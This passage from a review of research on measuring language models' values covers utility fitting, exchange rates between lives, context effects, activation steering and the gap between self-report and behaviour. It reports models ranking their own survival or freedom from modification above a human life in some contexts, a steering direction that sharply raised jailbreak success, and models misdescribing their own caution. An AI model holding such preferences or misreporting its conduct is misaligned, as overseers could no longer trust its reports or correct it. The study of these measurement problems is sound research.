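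Mazeika and colleagues also presented outcomes to the networks one at a time and trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's internal activations, to predict the mean and spread of each outcome's utility. They then used the probes to predict which of two outcomes the model would choose. The probes did little better than chance for Llama 3.2 1B, but for Llama 3.3 70B they were nearly as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the choices.

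The model's activations therefore contain information that predicts its choices before it compares anything. This is evidence against the view that each answer is an unrelated reaction to a particular pair. But a probe can detect information that the network never uses to choose, and a network that had learned how desirable people generally find each outcome would give the same result. Distinguishing these possibilities requires changing the activations and checking whether the choices change too.

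### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely discussed results in *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates. For each country, the team fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people there:

U(N) = a ln N + b

On this curve, each doubling of N adds the same amount of utility. Setting two countries' curves equal gives the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as a given number in the other. By this calculation, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life.

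Because of the logarithm, a mild preference can produce a large exchange rate. In an invented example, a is 0.2 for both countries and b is 0.46 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then has the same utility as e^(0.46/0.2), or about ten, American lives. But if the combined spread is 1, the model would choose the Japanese life over one American life only 68% of the time.

The prompt describes the options as observations about the state of the world and asks which state the model would prefer. Preferring one piece of news to another does not show how a model would allocate medicine if it had to. Mazeika and colleagues also note that GPT-4o may deny preferring people from one country over another when asked outright. They take the fitted utilities as the better guide to its preferences, though the choices and the denial are both verbal answers to a question.

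One analysis comes closer to testing for a value dimension. The team fitted utilities for 150 American policy proposals, both for language models and for politicians simulated by Llama 3.3 70B, and ran a principal component analysis on them. The first component separated left from right, but most of the language models sat close together, so the spread came largely from the simulated politicians. The simulated Bernie Sanders's utilities correlated at 0.98 with those of the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and at 0.13 with those of the simulated Donald Trump. The dimension may therefore reflect Llama's portrayal of American politics more than differences between language models.

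### Forcing a choice on an indifferent model

*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), which ranks films by models' preferences, gives the main argument for forced choice. Developers train models to hedge when asked for value judgements, so an open question may produce only an evasive answer. Requiring a model to pick one of two options may reveal a leaning that an open question would not.

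The format also requires an answer even from a model that has no leaning. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare lives in the 11 countries from the exchange-rate analysis, using two versions of a rating scale. Its answers ranked the countries when the scale had no neutral midpoint, but when a midpoint labeled "No preference" was available, GPT-4o chose it for every pair. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not fit log curves, so their experiment reproduces the unequal treatment of countries but not the exchange rates.

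Mazeika and colleagues partly explain why some choices depend on the order of the options. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. They interpret always answering "A" as a way of expressing indifference. Averaging the two orders turns these answers into a 50% preference for each option, and this made the utilities fit better in a wide range of models.

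Averaging over both orders deals with indifference only if the model breaks ties by position. If it breaks them by content, for example by picking the country its training texts mention more often in connection with illness, it will choose the same option in both orders and the Thurstonian model will show a preference. The car example could also be explained by a habit of answering "A" that overrides weak preferences. Averaging would then erase those preferences, and most preferences between one life and another may be weak.

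The neutral answer also doesn't prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally, since post-training would encourage it to say so. A better test would offer the neutral option while varying how many people each side saves. A model that is indifferent to country should switch to the larger group as soon as the numbers differ. A model with a real tenfold exchange rate should keep choosing the smaller group from the country it favors until the other group is nearly ten times as large.

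### Rating against ranking

Some direct evidence suggests that comparisons are steadier than ratings. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) had several language models judge how strongly texts expressed each of Schwartz's values, using 10,000 texts per value. In one condition, the models scored each text from −10 to 10. In the other, they ranked texts against each other, mostly in pairs, and a statistical model similar to Thurstone's converted the rankings to the same scale.

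| Measure | Rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between models judging the same text | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Judgements that flip between support and opposition | 48% | 29% |
| Average change when the prompt is paraphrased | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on which text ranks higher | 77.4% | 84.2% |

Some of this advantage comes from the procedure. Each ranking score combines many comparisons, which averages out noise, and converting every judge's results to a common range removes any tendency to score all texts high or low. Removing that tendency would not explain the better agreement with human labels on which of two texts ranks higher, because a uniform shift leaves the order unchanged. It would be fairer to average as many ratings of each text as there are comparisons behind its ranking score.

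The experiment tested how models judge other people's texts, not what the models themselves prefer. For value tests, the lesson is that ranking removes one important artefact but also discards information about how strongly a model holds its values overall. A model that ranks honesty above kindness may care strongly about both or about neither. Much of the disagreement also remained under ranking, with 29% of judgements still flipping between support and opposition.

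### The same choices inside a task

When people use a deployed model, value judgements usually come up while it is writing something for them, and they rarely ask it to choose directly between two outcomes. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik and colleagues tested the effect of this context by presenting identical choices as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They compared the results with those from a prompt that stated no task. In the task prompts, one line before the options named the task, and another after them told the model to reason within it. The model could write up to 768 tokens before choosing A or B.

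The experiment collected over 1.2 million choices from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. About half of the choices compared 50 outcomes in six categories, and the researchers fitted Thurstonian utilities to these separately for each context. The overall order stayed largely the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But on average across the five models, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts.

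The two figures are compatible. In a list of 50, a rank correlation of 0.96 allows a typical shift of about four places, enough to reorder neighbouring outcomes without moving nuclear war anywhere near a gift of money. The average shift was 2.5 places, and it varied by category:

| Category | Average shift in rank | Significant comparisons between contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 3.1 | 34% |
| Human life | 2.9 | 24% |
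| The model's own survival and values | 2.7 | 22% |
| AI resources and access | 2.7 | 19% |
| Money | 2.1 | 20% |
| World events | 1.4 | 7% |

A shift of a few places in the ranking can change an auditor's conclusion. In school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in video scripts and for none in the other three contexts. An auditor who tested only one context could therefore report that Claude puts human life first or that it often does not, depending on the context.

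Exchange rates also changed with context. Trhlik and colleagues calculated them by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. These rates compare utilities rather than numbers of lives, so they can't be used to estimate how far the tenfold American–Japanese rate would move. Comparing the largest and smallest of five estimates also exaggerates noise, and the rates become erratic when the denominator is close to zero. Between two contexts, the rate typically differed by a factor of about 1.55 for the median pair.

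Claude's ratios had the largest median variation, 3.68-fold, and Llama 3.1 8B's had the smallest, 1.69-fold. Llama's noisier choices should have made its ratios vary more, so Claude's greater sensitivity is probably real. More capable models may choose more coherently within a context and respond more to a change of context.

### Context compared with rewording

The other half of the choices compared 15 countries on six traits. Four traits were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and two, democracy and life expectancy, were factual. For each trait, the researchers compared each pair of contexts to test whether the model favoured different countries. They repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with reworded prompts and at different temperatures.

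| Change | Significant tests in Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Rewording | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

These are shares of statistical tests, not of individual choices that flipped. The percentages quoted earlier for the same model count changes in countries' ranks. Chance alone makes about 5% of tests significant at the usual threshold, so temperature had no detectable effect. The estimate for rewording is rough because it depends on three tests, but context clearly mattered more.

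Across all five models, context had a significant effect in 40% of tests on matters of taste and 31% of those on factual traits. Which country a model says has the higher life expectancy should not depend on whether it is writing a school essay or a Reddit post, so part of the context effect must come from something other than values, such as how carefully the model reasons or what it emphasises in each kind of writing.

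### A question with no stated task

A language model's answer always depends on the text before it. A bare choice between A and B is a distinctive kind of text that resembles an exam or a survey, and the model's answer reflects what usually follows such questions. This is a reason not to treat the answer to the bare question as the model's real opinion and the answers in other contexts as distortions of it.

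Trhlik and colleagues found that the bare question produced formal, essay-like reasoning with more hedging than any other context. In the utility experiment, it also differed more from the remaining contexts than any other context except the Reddit post. In the country experiment, relative to their own averages, all five models shifted towards richer countries when no task was stated and towards poorer ones in video scripts. An audit that uses only bare questions would therefore overstate how much these models favour rich countries in other kinds of writing.

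### What the context changes

The broad order of preferences is probably real and shared across language models. It survives changes of context, and newer models show similar coherence. Because models share it, it is little help in describing any particular one. Claude's preference for curing Alzheimer's disease over owing $100, for example, does not distinguish it from its competitors. In Hung's decomposition, shared preferences likewise accounted for far more variance than those specific to one model.

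The finer order depends more on context, so a utility measured in one context is a poor guide to its value in another. This order includes the comparisons that safety researchers care about most, such as the model's own survival against a human life. It could still reflect shared dimensions rather than item-specific responses. If a Reddit post raised the utility of every outcome that protects the model from modification, those items would share a dimension whose level changed with the task. Claude's results hint at this, because the Reddit context raised the utility of debt outcomes as a group. The published comparisons mostly concern individual ranks, which cannot establish such a dimension.

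Another possibility is that the model's preferences stay the same while its guess about what the user wants changes. Someone who asks for a Reddit post presumably wants it to sound like Reddit. The video script is close to ghostwriting, because the model has to write in the first person as the user who will deliver it. Trhlik and colleagues argue that deployment context, unlike an assigned persona, does not change who the model is supposed to be. This claim is less convincing for the video script than for the news article. They acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate a change in preferences from a change in what the model infers about the user.

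Researchers could separate the two explanations for the shift by telling the model, in every context, that the user has no view on the two outcomes and wants the model's own judgement. A shift caused by guessing at the user's wishes should then shrink. If a shift remained, that would suggest that the task itself alters how the model weighs the outcomes. Readers of the finished article would see the same preference in either case, but a developer would need a different remedy. Clearer instructions might remove the first kind of shift, while the second would probably require further training.

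## Value directions inside the network

A model's answers alone can't show whether a new task changed its preferences or only its guess about what the user wants. Researchers with access to the network can look for an internal state that produces the answers, alter it, and see which answers change.

### Finding a direction and steering along it

Each layer of a language model represents every token in a text as a list of numbers, called the token's activation. In Qwen2.5-7B, the list has 3,584 numbers. Researchers treat each activation as a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions and look for a direction along which the points move when some property of the text changes.

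If they can sort texts into two groups, such as responses that express benevolence and responses that don't, they can subtract one average from the other:

direction = mean activation of group 1 − mean activation of group 2

Without labels, researchers can run a principal component analysis on the activations and check what the first component tracks. Projecting a text's activation onto a direction found with or without labels gives the text a score.

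A score of this kind shows only that the activations contain some information. To test whether the direction affects answers, researchers change the activations while the model is processing a prompt, a method known as steering:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction

Careful experiments also add random directions of the same size, because any large disturbance can change an answer.

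### The valence-assent axis

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, looked for a direction common to many value judgements. They gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 statements on 40 topics, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." The model either supported or opposed each statement, or rated its support from 0 to 9. To find the direction, they analysed the activations just before the model answered, using 134 of the statements that it supported and opposed about equally often.

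At layer 28, the first component explained 26.3% of the variance in activations and correlated at 0.89 with the model's choice. No other component's correlation reached 0.3. The components from the two answer formats correlated at 0.76.

Steering along this component also changed whether the model classified news headlines as positive or negative. It shifted choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect" but had no detectable effect on choices between words such as "apple" and "banana".

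The team then derived two more axes, one from judgements of whether single words were positive or negative and one from simple facts about alphabetical order. They projected the same activations onto each axis. Positions on the judgement axis correlated at 0.96 with those on the word axis and at 0.995 with those on the factual axis. They concluded that one dimension carries both valence (what is good) and assent (what is true), and named it the valence-assent axis.

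Those two correlations overstate the similarity of the axes, which themselves correlated at only 0.56 and 0.64. Positions on two axes can correlate strongly even when the axes point in different directions. For example, if all the activations in the alphabet task lay on a single line, a second axis at 50 degrees to that line would multiply every position by 0.64, and positions on the two would correlate perfectly. Still, random directions in a space this large would correlate near zero, so the overlap is substantial.

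"True" here means what the model labels as true. In seven of the eight models tested, the axis separated statements by the model's own answers better than by whether they were correct. Gemma 2 9B labeled statements about alphabetical order correctly only 51% of the time, yet the axis perfectly separated the statements the model labeled true from those it labeled false.

Steering also affected the model's reasoning. When the researchers steered it to accept that "ice" comes before "house" in alphabetical order, it wrote that "i" comes before "h" and answered accordingly. On debatable topics, it selected evidence for whichever side it was steered towards. A model's stated reasons for a value judgement are therefore weak evidence of what produced the judgement.

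The main effects replicated in seven other instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. In every model, steering moved both value and sentiment judgements, and pressure towards a false answer led to more false reasoning consistent with that answer. The correlation between the judgement and factual axes ranged from 0.38 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.80 in the smallest Qwen model. The team tested no base models, so it is unclear whether the axis comes from pretraining or post-training.

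Some of the axis could also reflect a preference for early options or high numbers, because in the prompts support was always option A, positive sentiment was always the first of its two options, and higher ratings always meant a more favourable answer. This is unlikely to explain everything, since the word-pair task did swap the order of its options.

### A possible source of general factors

These results support part of the case for stable value dimensions, because changing a single internal quantity changes the answers to many different statements. But the quantity is too general to represent honesty, benevolence or any other particular value, because it also affects answers about the alphabet.

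The axis might also produce a general factor in questionnaires, though Lu and colleagues did not test this. The axis describes how one model's responses differ between statements, whereas a questionnaire factor usually describes how models differ from each other. The axis could produce such a factor only if models differed in their starting position on it, before reading any statement, or in how strongly that position affects their answers.

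A model that started far towards the positive end of the direction would show acquiescence if the direction mainly encoded assent, or give answers that look like social desirability bias if it mainly encoded valence.

Researchers could test this by steering one model in small steps while it completes a balanced questionnaire. If agreement rose on both ordinary and reverse-keyed items, that would suggest a general tendency to agree. They could then check whether the starting positions of many models predict their scores on the general factor. Activations from different networks have no common coordinates, so researchers would need to measure each model's position on its own scale, such as the distance between its typical "support" and "oppose" activations.

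### Directions for named values

Other researchers start with particular values. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) built directions for Schwartz's ten values from responses to 26,334 real user queries. For each value, they took the average activation of responses that expressed it and subtracted the average activation of responses that did not. They built one set of directions from ordinary responses and another from responses to prompts that told the model to prioritise the value.

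In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding a value's direction raised that value's score on a six-point questionnaire by an average of 1.86 points for ordinary directions and 2.44 for prompted ones. The components shared by the two sets of directions also partly reproduced Schwartz's circular arrangement of values, matching his four broad groups better than the ten separate values.

However, the prompted directions also shared a component that was not specific to any one value. Subtracting each ordinary direction from its prompted counterpart gave ten differences that pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Steering Llama 3.1 8B along the mean of these differences raised the success rate of jailbreak prompts, which try to override safety training, from 13.3% to 97.2% on AdvBench. A "benevolence" direction extracted with prompts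 may therefore partly represent obedience to the prompt.

In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested the circle more directly with 20 values. They subtracted the average of all 20 directions from each one, then checked whether the similarities between the resulting directions followed the distances in Schwartz's theory. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the best extraction method gave a rank correlation of 0.51 with the theory. The same method gave 0.33 in the instruction-tuned version.

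Subtracting the average removes whatever the 20 directions share, which could include an axis like the one Lu and colleagues found. Once that common part is gone, the directions for different values have some of the expected structure, but this doesn't show that each value has an independent direction. The structure could also come from similarities in meaning, since text about benevolence resembles text about universalism regardless of the model's own values.

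The results depended heavily on how the directions were extracted. Directions optimised to produce the desired answers steered about as well as directions computed by averaging activations, but the optimised ones showed no significant match with Schwartz's theory. Steering along the averaged directions also tended to raise compatible values and lower opposing ones, while the optimised directions affected other values less predictably. An auditor who measured only the target value would miss this difference.

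Results in personality research also depend on the method. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five test as 406 fictional characters. They used regression to find the directions that best predicted the characters' scores, and these were close to perpendicular for different traits. The directions of greatest variance carried no apparent trait information and did not reliably steer the model. In contrast, *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports a cosine similarity of −0.55 between the directions for agreeableness and neuroticism and 0.37 between those for agreeableness and openness. Near-perpendicular directions are therefore not enough to show that a model's traits are independent.

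Behavioural factors may also lack matching directions in activation space. In an earlier version of its experiment, *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* compared 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each fine-tuned towards a different trait. A shift common to all the copies made up about half the length of each copy's direction. After the researchers removed this shift, traits that were opposites in behaviour were no more opposed in activation space than random pairs. Of six behavioural factors, only empathy reappeared in the activations more clearly than expected by chance.

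### Transfer across personas and languages

A persona vector is a direction in a network's activations that represents a character trait, usually calculated as the difference between activations for responses that express the trait and responses that suppress it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) built vectors for 240 traits in this way and kept only traits that prompts could clearly switch on and off. This filter selects traits that a model can portray on request, which may differ from the traits it shows without instructions.

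One vector can also combine several tendencies. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) divides "evil" into categories that include harm as a means to an end and harm for pleasure. The vector for evil kept changing direction during pretraining. The mix of harmful responses changed too, with the share involving harm for pleasure growing early on.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes work by Gilg and colleagues on a direction that measures how much a model likes a task. In the default assistant, the direction is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. When the model plays an evil character, the same direction becomes strongly active for phishing. The direction therefore measures the preferences of whichever character the model is playing, so a reading from the default assistant may not hold when the model plays another character.

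The evidence is mixed on whether value directions carry over between languages. The directions that Han and colleagues extracted from English also raised questionnaire scores in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, by 1.29 to 2.13 points for the ordinary set. But all four languages have plenty of training text. According to *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), the vector for the assistant character had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 with its English version in languages with the most training data and 0.71 in those with the least.

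Context can also cancel the effect of steering. Frising and Balcells could make Llama choose more extraverted or introverted statements about itself, but only when the prompt contained no character description. With a description of an extravert in the prompt, steering had no observable effect. They also saw little change in open-ended responses.

### Effects on conduct

Most steering experiments measure questionnaire answers or written text. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared self-reports with choices in two games. The model decides how many cards to turn over in one game and how far to inflate a balloon in the other. In both, going further offers more reward but a greater risk of loss.

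They built directions from four sources and tested them in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the median effect in standard deviations of the effects from random directions. They counted an effect as real only if it exceeded 3.5 standard deviations.

| Source of the direction | Effect on game choices | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in the game | 6.2 | 6.9 on personality items, 33.4 on risk items |
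| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Directions built from trait descriptions changed how models described themselves but not how they behaved. Directions built from the models' own choices mainly changed their behavior. Only task instructions changed both, and their effect on game choices fell to 32% of its original size after the researchers removed cues such as a preference for larger quantities.

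A direction built from choices in one game changed behaviour there but kept only 7% of its effect in the other game. This resembles an item-specific response more than a general attitude to risk. By combining two directions, the team could make a model report more caution while taking more risk, or the reverse. This worked in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model.

Han and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games. Steering towards power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, and steering towards benevolence reduced both. The effects may have carried over to the games because Han's team derived the directions from the model's own responses to users, which are also text. Kocielnik's team studied only one trait in small models making single decisions, so their result may not hold for every value.

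### Decoding a concept and holding it as a value

A probe can predict a concept accurately from activations without measuring that concept alone. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a simple example. Let T be 1 if a text has the target property and 0 otherwise, and let N do the same for an unrelated property. Compare two scores:

score 1 = T

score 2 = T + 0.5N

Score 2 is at least 1 when the target is present and at most 0.5 when it is absent. Both scores therefore separate the two groups perfectly, but only score 2 changes when N changes and T stays the same.

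Klein found the same problem in probes that detect whether restaurant reviews praised the service. In the training data, opinions of the service usually matched opinions of the food. Among the probes for Qwen2.5-7B that were statistically as accurate as the best one, changing only the opinion of the food moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between the scores for good and bad service. Training on data without that correlation greatly reduced the effect. Similarly, a probe for honesty could measure politeness if its honest training examples were also polite.

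Even a probe that measures the right concept cannot show that the model values it. A model needs to represent cruelty to write a villain, recognise abuse or refuse a cruel request. Its activations could contain the same concept in all three cases, even though it doesn't favour cruelty in any of them. The utility probes described earlier have the same limit.

Steering can show that a direction can affect answers, but it may push the network into a state it would not otherwise reach. A direction would be better evidence of an honesty value if its activation without steering predicted whether the model told the truth in new situations and roles. Suppressing the direction should also shift answers to all the honesty items in proportion to their loadings, which is the causal test described earlier.

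## Whether questionnaire scores predict behaviour

A factor can pass every reliability check and still reflect only how models describe themselves. Suppose post-training teaches models a standard description of a careful assistant, and some models learn it more thoroughly than others. Those models would endorse every statement about caution more strongly, so the items would correlate, Cronbach's alpha would be high and the factor would reappear in new runs. The same models might still be no more careful than others when a user asks for something risky.

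To test whether questionnaire scores predict behaviour, researchers have to measure behaviour separately. This is the hardest test for a score, because a score can fail it even when the questionnaire items agree closely with one another. Some studies rank models by their scores and check whether their behaviour gives the same ranking. Others rank the values of a single model and check whether its responses to users favour the values that scored highest. Only the first kind of study can help someone choose between models.

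### A questionnaire written for language models

A human test may fail to predict what models do because of its human vocabulary. Juan Manuel Contreras ruled out that explanation in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or hedging. One item is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." Models rate their agreement with 240 of the items on a five-point scale, and for the other 60 they choose among four possible responses to a request. He gave every item to each of 25 models 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

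Contreras ran a factor analysis of the 240 rating items on half of the runs. Parallel analysis suggested 19 factors, many of them small, but Contreras kept five because that solution replicated best and was the easiest to interpret. The five factors were internally consistent, with an alpha of at least 0.93 for each, and their loadings closely matched those in the other half of the runs, with a congruence of at least 0.957. But confirmatory fit was poor, with a comparative fit index of 0.53 when each item could load on only one factor and 0.65 when items could load on several.

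The behavioural test used 20 ordinary user prompts, four for each factor. Each model answered each prompt five times, which produced 2,500 responses. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these on the five traits, and three language models rated all 2,500, except that each skipped responses from its own developer's models.

| Factor | What a high score claims | Self-report and human ratings | Human and machine ratings | Reliability of human ratings | Self-report and human ratings, corrected for noise |
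|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | Keeps to the request, withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | Refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | Gives original, confident opinions | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

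Models' self-reports correlated with human ratings at 0.09 on average, while human and machine ratings correlated at 0.51. If scores are roughly normally distributed, self-reports and human ratings would rank two models in the same order on a trait only 53% of the time. Human and machine ratings would do so 67% of the time.

The failure is most informative for guardedness, or caution, because human and machine ratings agreed more on it than on any other trait. Claude Opus 4.6's questionnaire answers put it two standard deviations below the average model in guardedness, but human raters found it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick's answers also put it slightly below average, but raters placed it almost two standard deviations above. An earlier version of the analysis reported a positive correlation for guardedness, which disappeared when Contreras corrected the scoring to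 reverse items with negative loadings.

### Correcting for noisy ratings

Noise in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero, so a weak result might only mean that the human ratings were unreliable. If the errors are random,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of questionnaire × reliability of ratings)

To estimate the reliability of the ratings, Contreras repeatedly split each model's ratings into random halves and correlated the two sets of averages across the 25 models. After adjusting for the smaller number of ratings in each half, he found a reliability of 0.62 for guardedness. The questionnaire scores had a reliability of 0.975 across runs. Even if the questionnaire and the ratings measured exactly the same trait, they would therefore correlate at only about 0.78, the square root of 0.62 × 0.975. Dividing the observed correlation of −0.14 by 0.78 gives the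 corrected value of −0.18, so noise does not explain the lack of a positive correlation.

The ceiling of 0.78 is probably too high for predicting how cautious a model is in general. People rated an average of only 12 responses per model, and several people often rated the same response, so one unusual response could raise the scores in both halves. A lower ceiling would make the correction larger, but it could not make a negative estimate positive.

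Correcting for the ratings' unreliability changes the conclusion for verbosity. The ratings had a reliability of 0.31, which limits the correlation to at most 0.56, and the observed correlation of 0.40 is 71% of that. Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted the number of words a model wrote (0.12), but it predicted offers of further help better (0.35). This fits the questionnaire items, which are mostly about unrequested extras. Contreras suggests that developers care more about caution than about elaboration, so models may learn in post-training to call themselves careful however they act.

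The 95% interval for the average correlation between self-report and human ratings runs from −0.07 to 0.18, which rules out a moderate average correlation. But 25 models are too few to settle most of the individual traits. A strong positive relationship is unlikely for guardedness, where the upper end of the interval is 0.16, or about 0.2 after correction. For boldness, the upper end is 0.47, or 0.67 after correction, so a useful relationship is still possible. Even the result for verbosity is uncertain, because its interval includes zero. If the true correlation were 0.40, a study of this size would detect it only about half the time, and Contreras estimates that a dependable test would need about 50 models. The 25 models also came from only 17 developers, so they provide less evidence than 25 independent models would.

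Models' scores on the rating items did not predict even their scores on the scenario items written for the same 12 themes. Contreras found an average correlation of −0.07 between the two. A mismatch with actual behaviour is unsurprising if asking models what they would do in a described situation ranks them differently from asking what they generally do. However, each theme had only five scenario items, and the themes were a guide for writing items, not the five factors that emerged.

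Using language models as raters could have made self-reports look more predictive of behaviour than they are. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with machine ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.04, without correction for testing several traits), but it persisted after controls for length and formatting. The raters and the rated models may have learned the same idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, which could explain the difference.

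### Tests matched to tasks

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) paired three established psychometric tests for humans with tasks that users might give a model. They tested 17 models but compared test scores with behaviour in only 16, because one model could not follow the task instructions.

| Test | Task | Measure of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
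| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | 48 reference letters for men and women | Difference in gender-stereotyped words |
| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | 200 housing enquiries from white and Black users | Difference in the prosperity of recommended neighbourhoods |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Advice on 227 dilemmas | Share of advice that favours care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity |

None of the tests had more than a weak positive correlation with behaviour on its task, and for sexism and racism the correlations were negative. Models that gave less prejudiced answers tended to write more stereotyped letters and to recommend more unequal neighbourhoods. The tests did relate to one another as psychological theory predicts, which could have made them appear valid if behaviour had not been measured. For example, models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism,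 with a rank correlation of 0.47.

Random variation in the tasks cannot explain these results, because the published averages and spreads over five random seeds imply a reliability of roughly 0.8 for the letters and 0.99 for the housing recommendations.

Model size may explain part of the negative correlation for racism. On an index of neighbourhood prosperity, the gap between recommendations to white and Black users was 0.01 for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 2.37 for the largest. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap rose steadily with size, from 0.86 to 3.21. A model can recommend prosperous neighbourhoods unequally only if it can identify them. If larger models are also better at identifying the acceptable answer to a question about prejudice, size alone would make the correlation negative. Even so, someone who chose a model for its low racism score would tend to get one with a larger gap in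 its recommendations.

The letter task has a flaw that could affect the scores for sexism. Its list of "communal" words, which are supposed to be stereotypically female, includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Because "her" is the female equivalent of both "him" and "his", letters about women will contain more of the listed words even if the writer describes men and women identically. The size of this effect depends on how often a model uses pronouns, which has little to do with sexism.

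A questionnaire about attitudes to women is also very different from a reference letter. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared statements with behaviour that matched them much more closely. They took 155 statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and reworded each as a claim about the advice a model gives. For example, a statement about putting yourself in another person's shoes when upset with them became a claim that the model recommends doing so. They then used these statements to write 2,262 scenarios in which a user asks for advice and one of two possible actions fits the statement. The 25 models replied in their own words, and another model identified which action they recommended.

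Self-reports still predicted the recommendations poorly. For instance, models often endorsed thinking before acting but recommended impulsive actions. Each model's recommendations were fairly consistent, however. Even when human participants were evenly divided over a scenario, repeated responses from one model agreed more than 91% of the time on average. This combination could mean that a model has a fixed but separate response to each scenario. It could also come from a general rule with sensible exceptions, because someone who believes in thinking before acting might still tell a friend to accept a good offer at once.

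### Value profiles in realistic situations

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared how eight open models ranked Schwartz's ten values in questionnaires and in realistic conversations. For each of 104 real queries, they computed the probability that a model would write each of five ready-made responses. Earlier ratings by 681 people had linked many of the responses to particular values or personality traits.

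Two versions of the Schwartz questionnaire gave value rankings that correlated at 0.74 on average, but rankings from response probabilities correlated with those from either version at only about 0.3. The gap was at least as large for the Big Five. Across models, the correlation between the response-probability rankings and those from the 40-item Schwartz version ranged from 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B to −0.08 for Qwen 3 30B.

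Song and colleagues think models recognise what a questionnaire item measures and give a suitable answer. In an earlier version of their experiment, ten models identified the value behind 89% of items in the 40-item questionnaire but only 19.9% of the realistic items. When the researchers rewrote questionnaire items to make their purpose less obvious, answers to items about the same value became less consistent. Some of the correlation between such items may therefore come from a model recognising the same topic in both, which would look like a value dimension in a factor analysis.

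The measure of behaviour has its own weaknesses. It adds up the log-probabilities of all the words in a response, so longer responses score lower. It also averages these scores without subtracting the scores of the other responses to the same query. A value could therefore rank low because its responses were long or concerned unusual subjects. Adjusting for length did not remove the gap between questionnaires and response probabilities, but comparing each response with its alternatives would be a fairer test.

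*Knowing But Not Doing* compares models with people. The researchers turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 questions, each with four actions written to express different values. In one, a separated parent objects to an ex-partner introducing their three-year-old to a new girlfriend. The options include insisting on being consulted in future and reminding the ex-partner of the family's traditions. Ten models and 47 people answered both questions of this kind and the 40-item questionnaire. The value profiles from the two tests correlated at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

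With only ten values in each profile, correlations of 0.32 and 0.41 are too close to show that people are more consistent. These weak correlations may also reflect the options more than the respondents. The average scenario profiles of people and models correlated at 0.99, as we would expect if the actions written for some values were better advice. For example, even among people who value tradition highly, few would settle a dispute about a new partner by appealing to family traditions. Misunderstanding the actions is probably not the main reason for the models' weak correlation, since the four models given a further test picked the action expressing a named value 88.7% of the time.

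The ten models' scenario profiles were also almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. Because the profiles differ so little, predicting them from a questionnaire would be little help in choosing between models.

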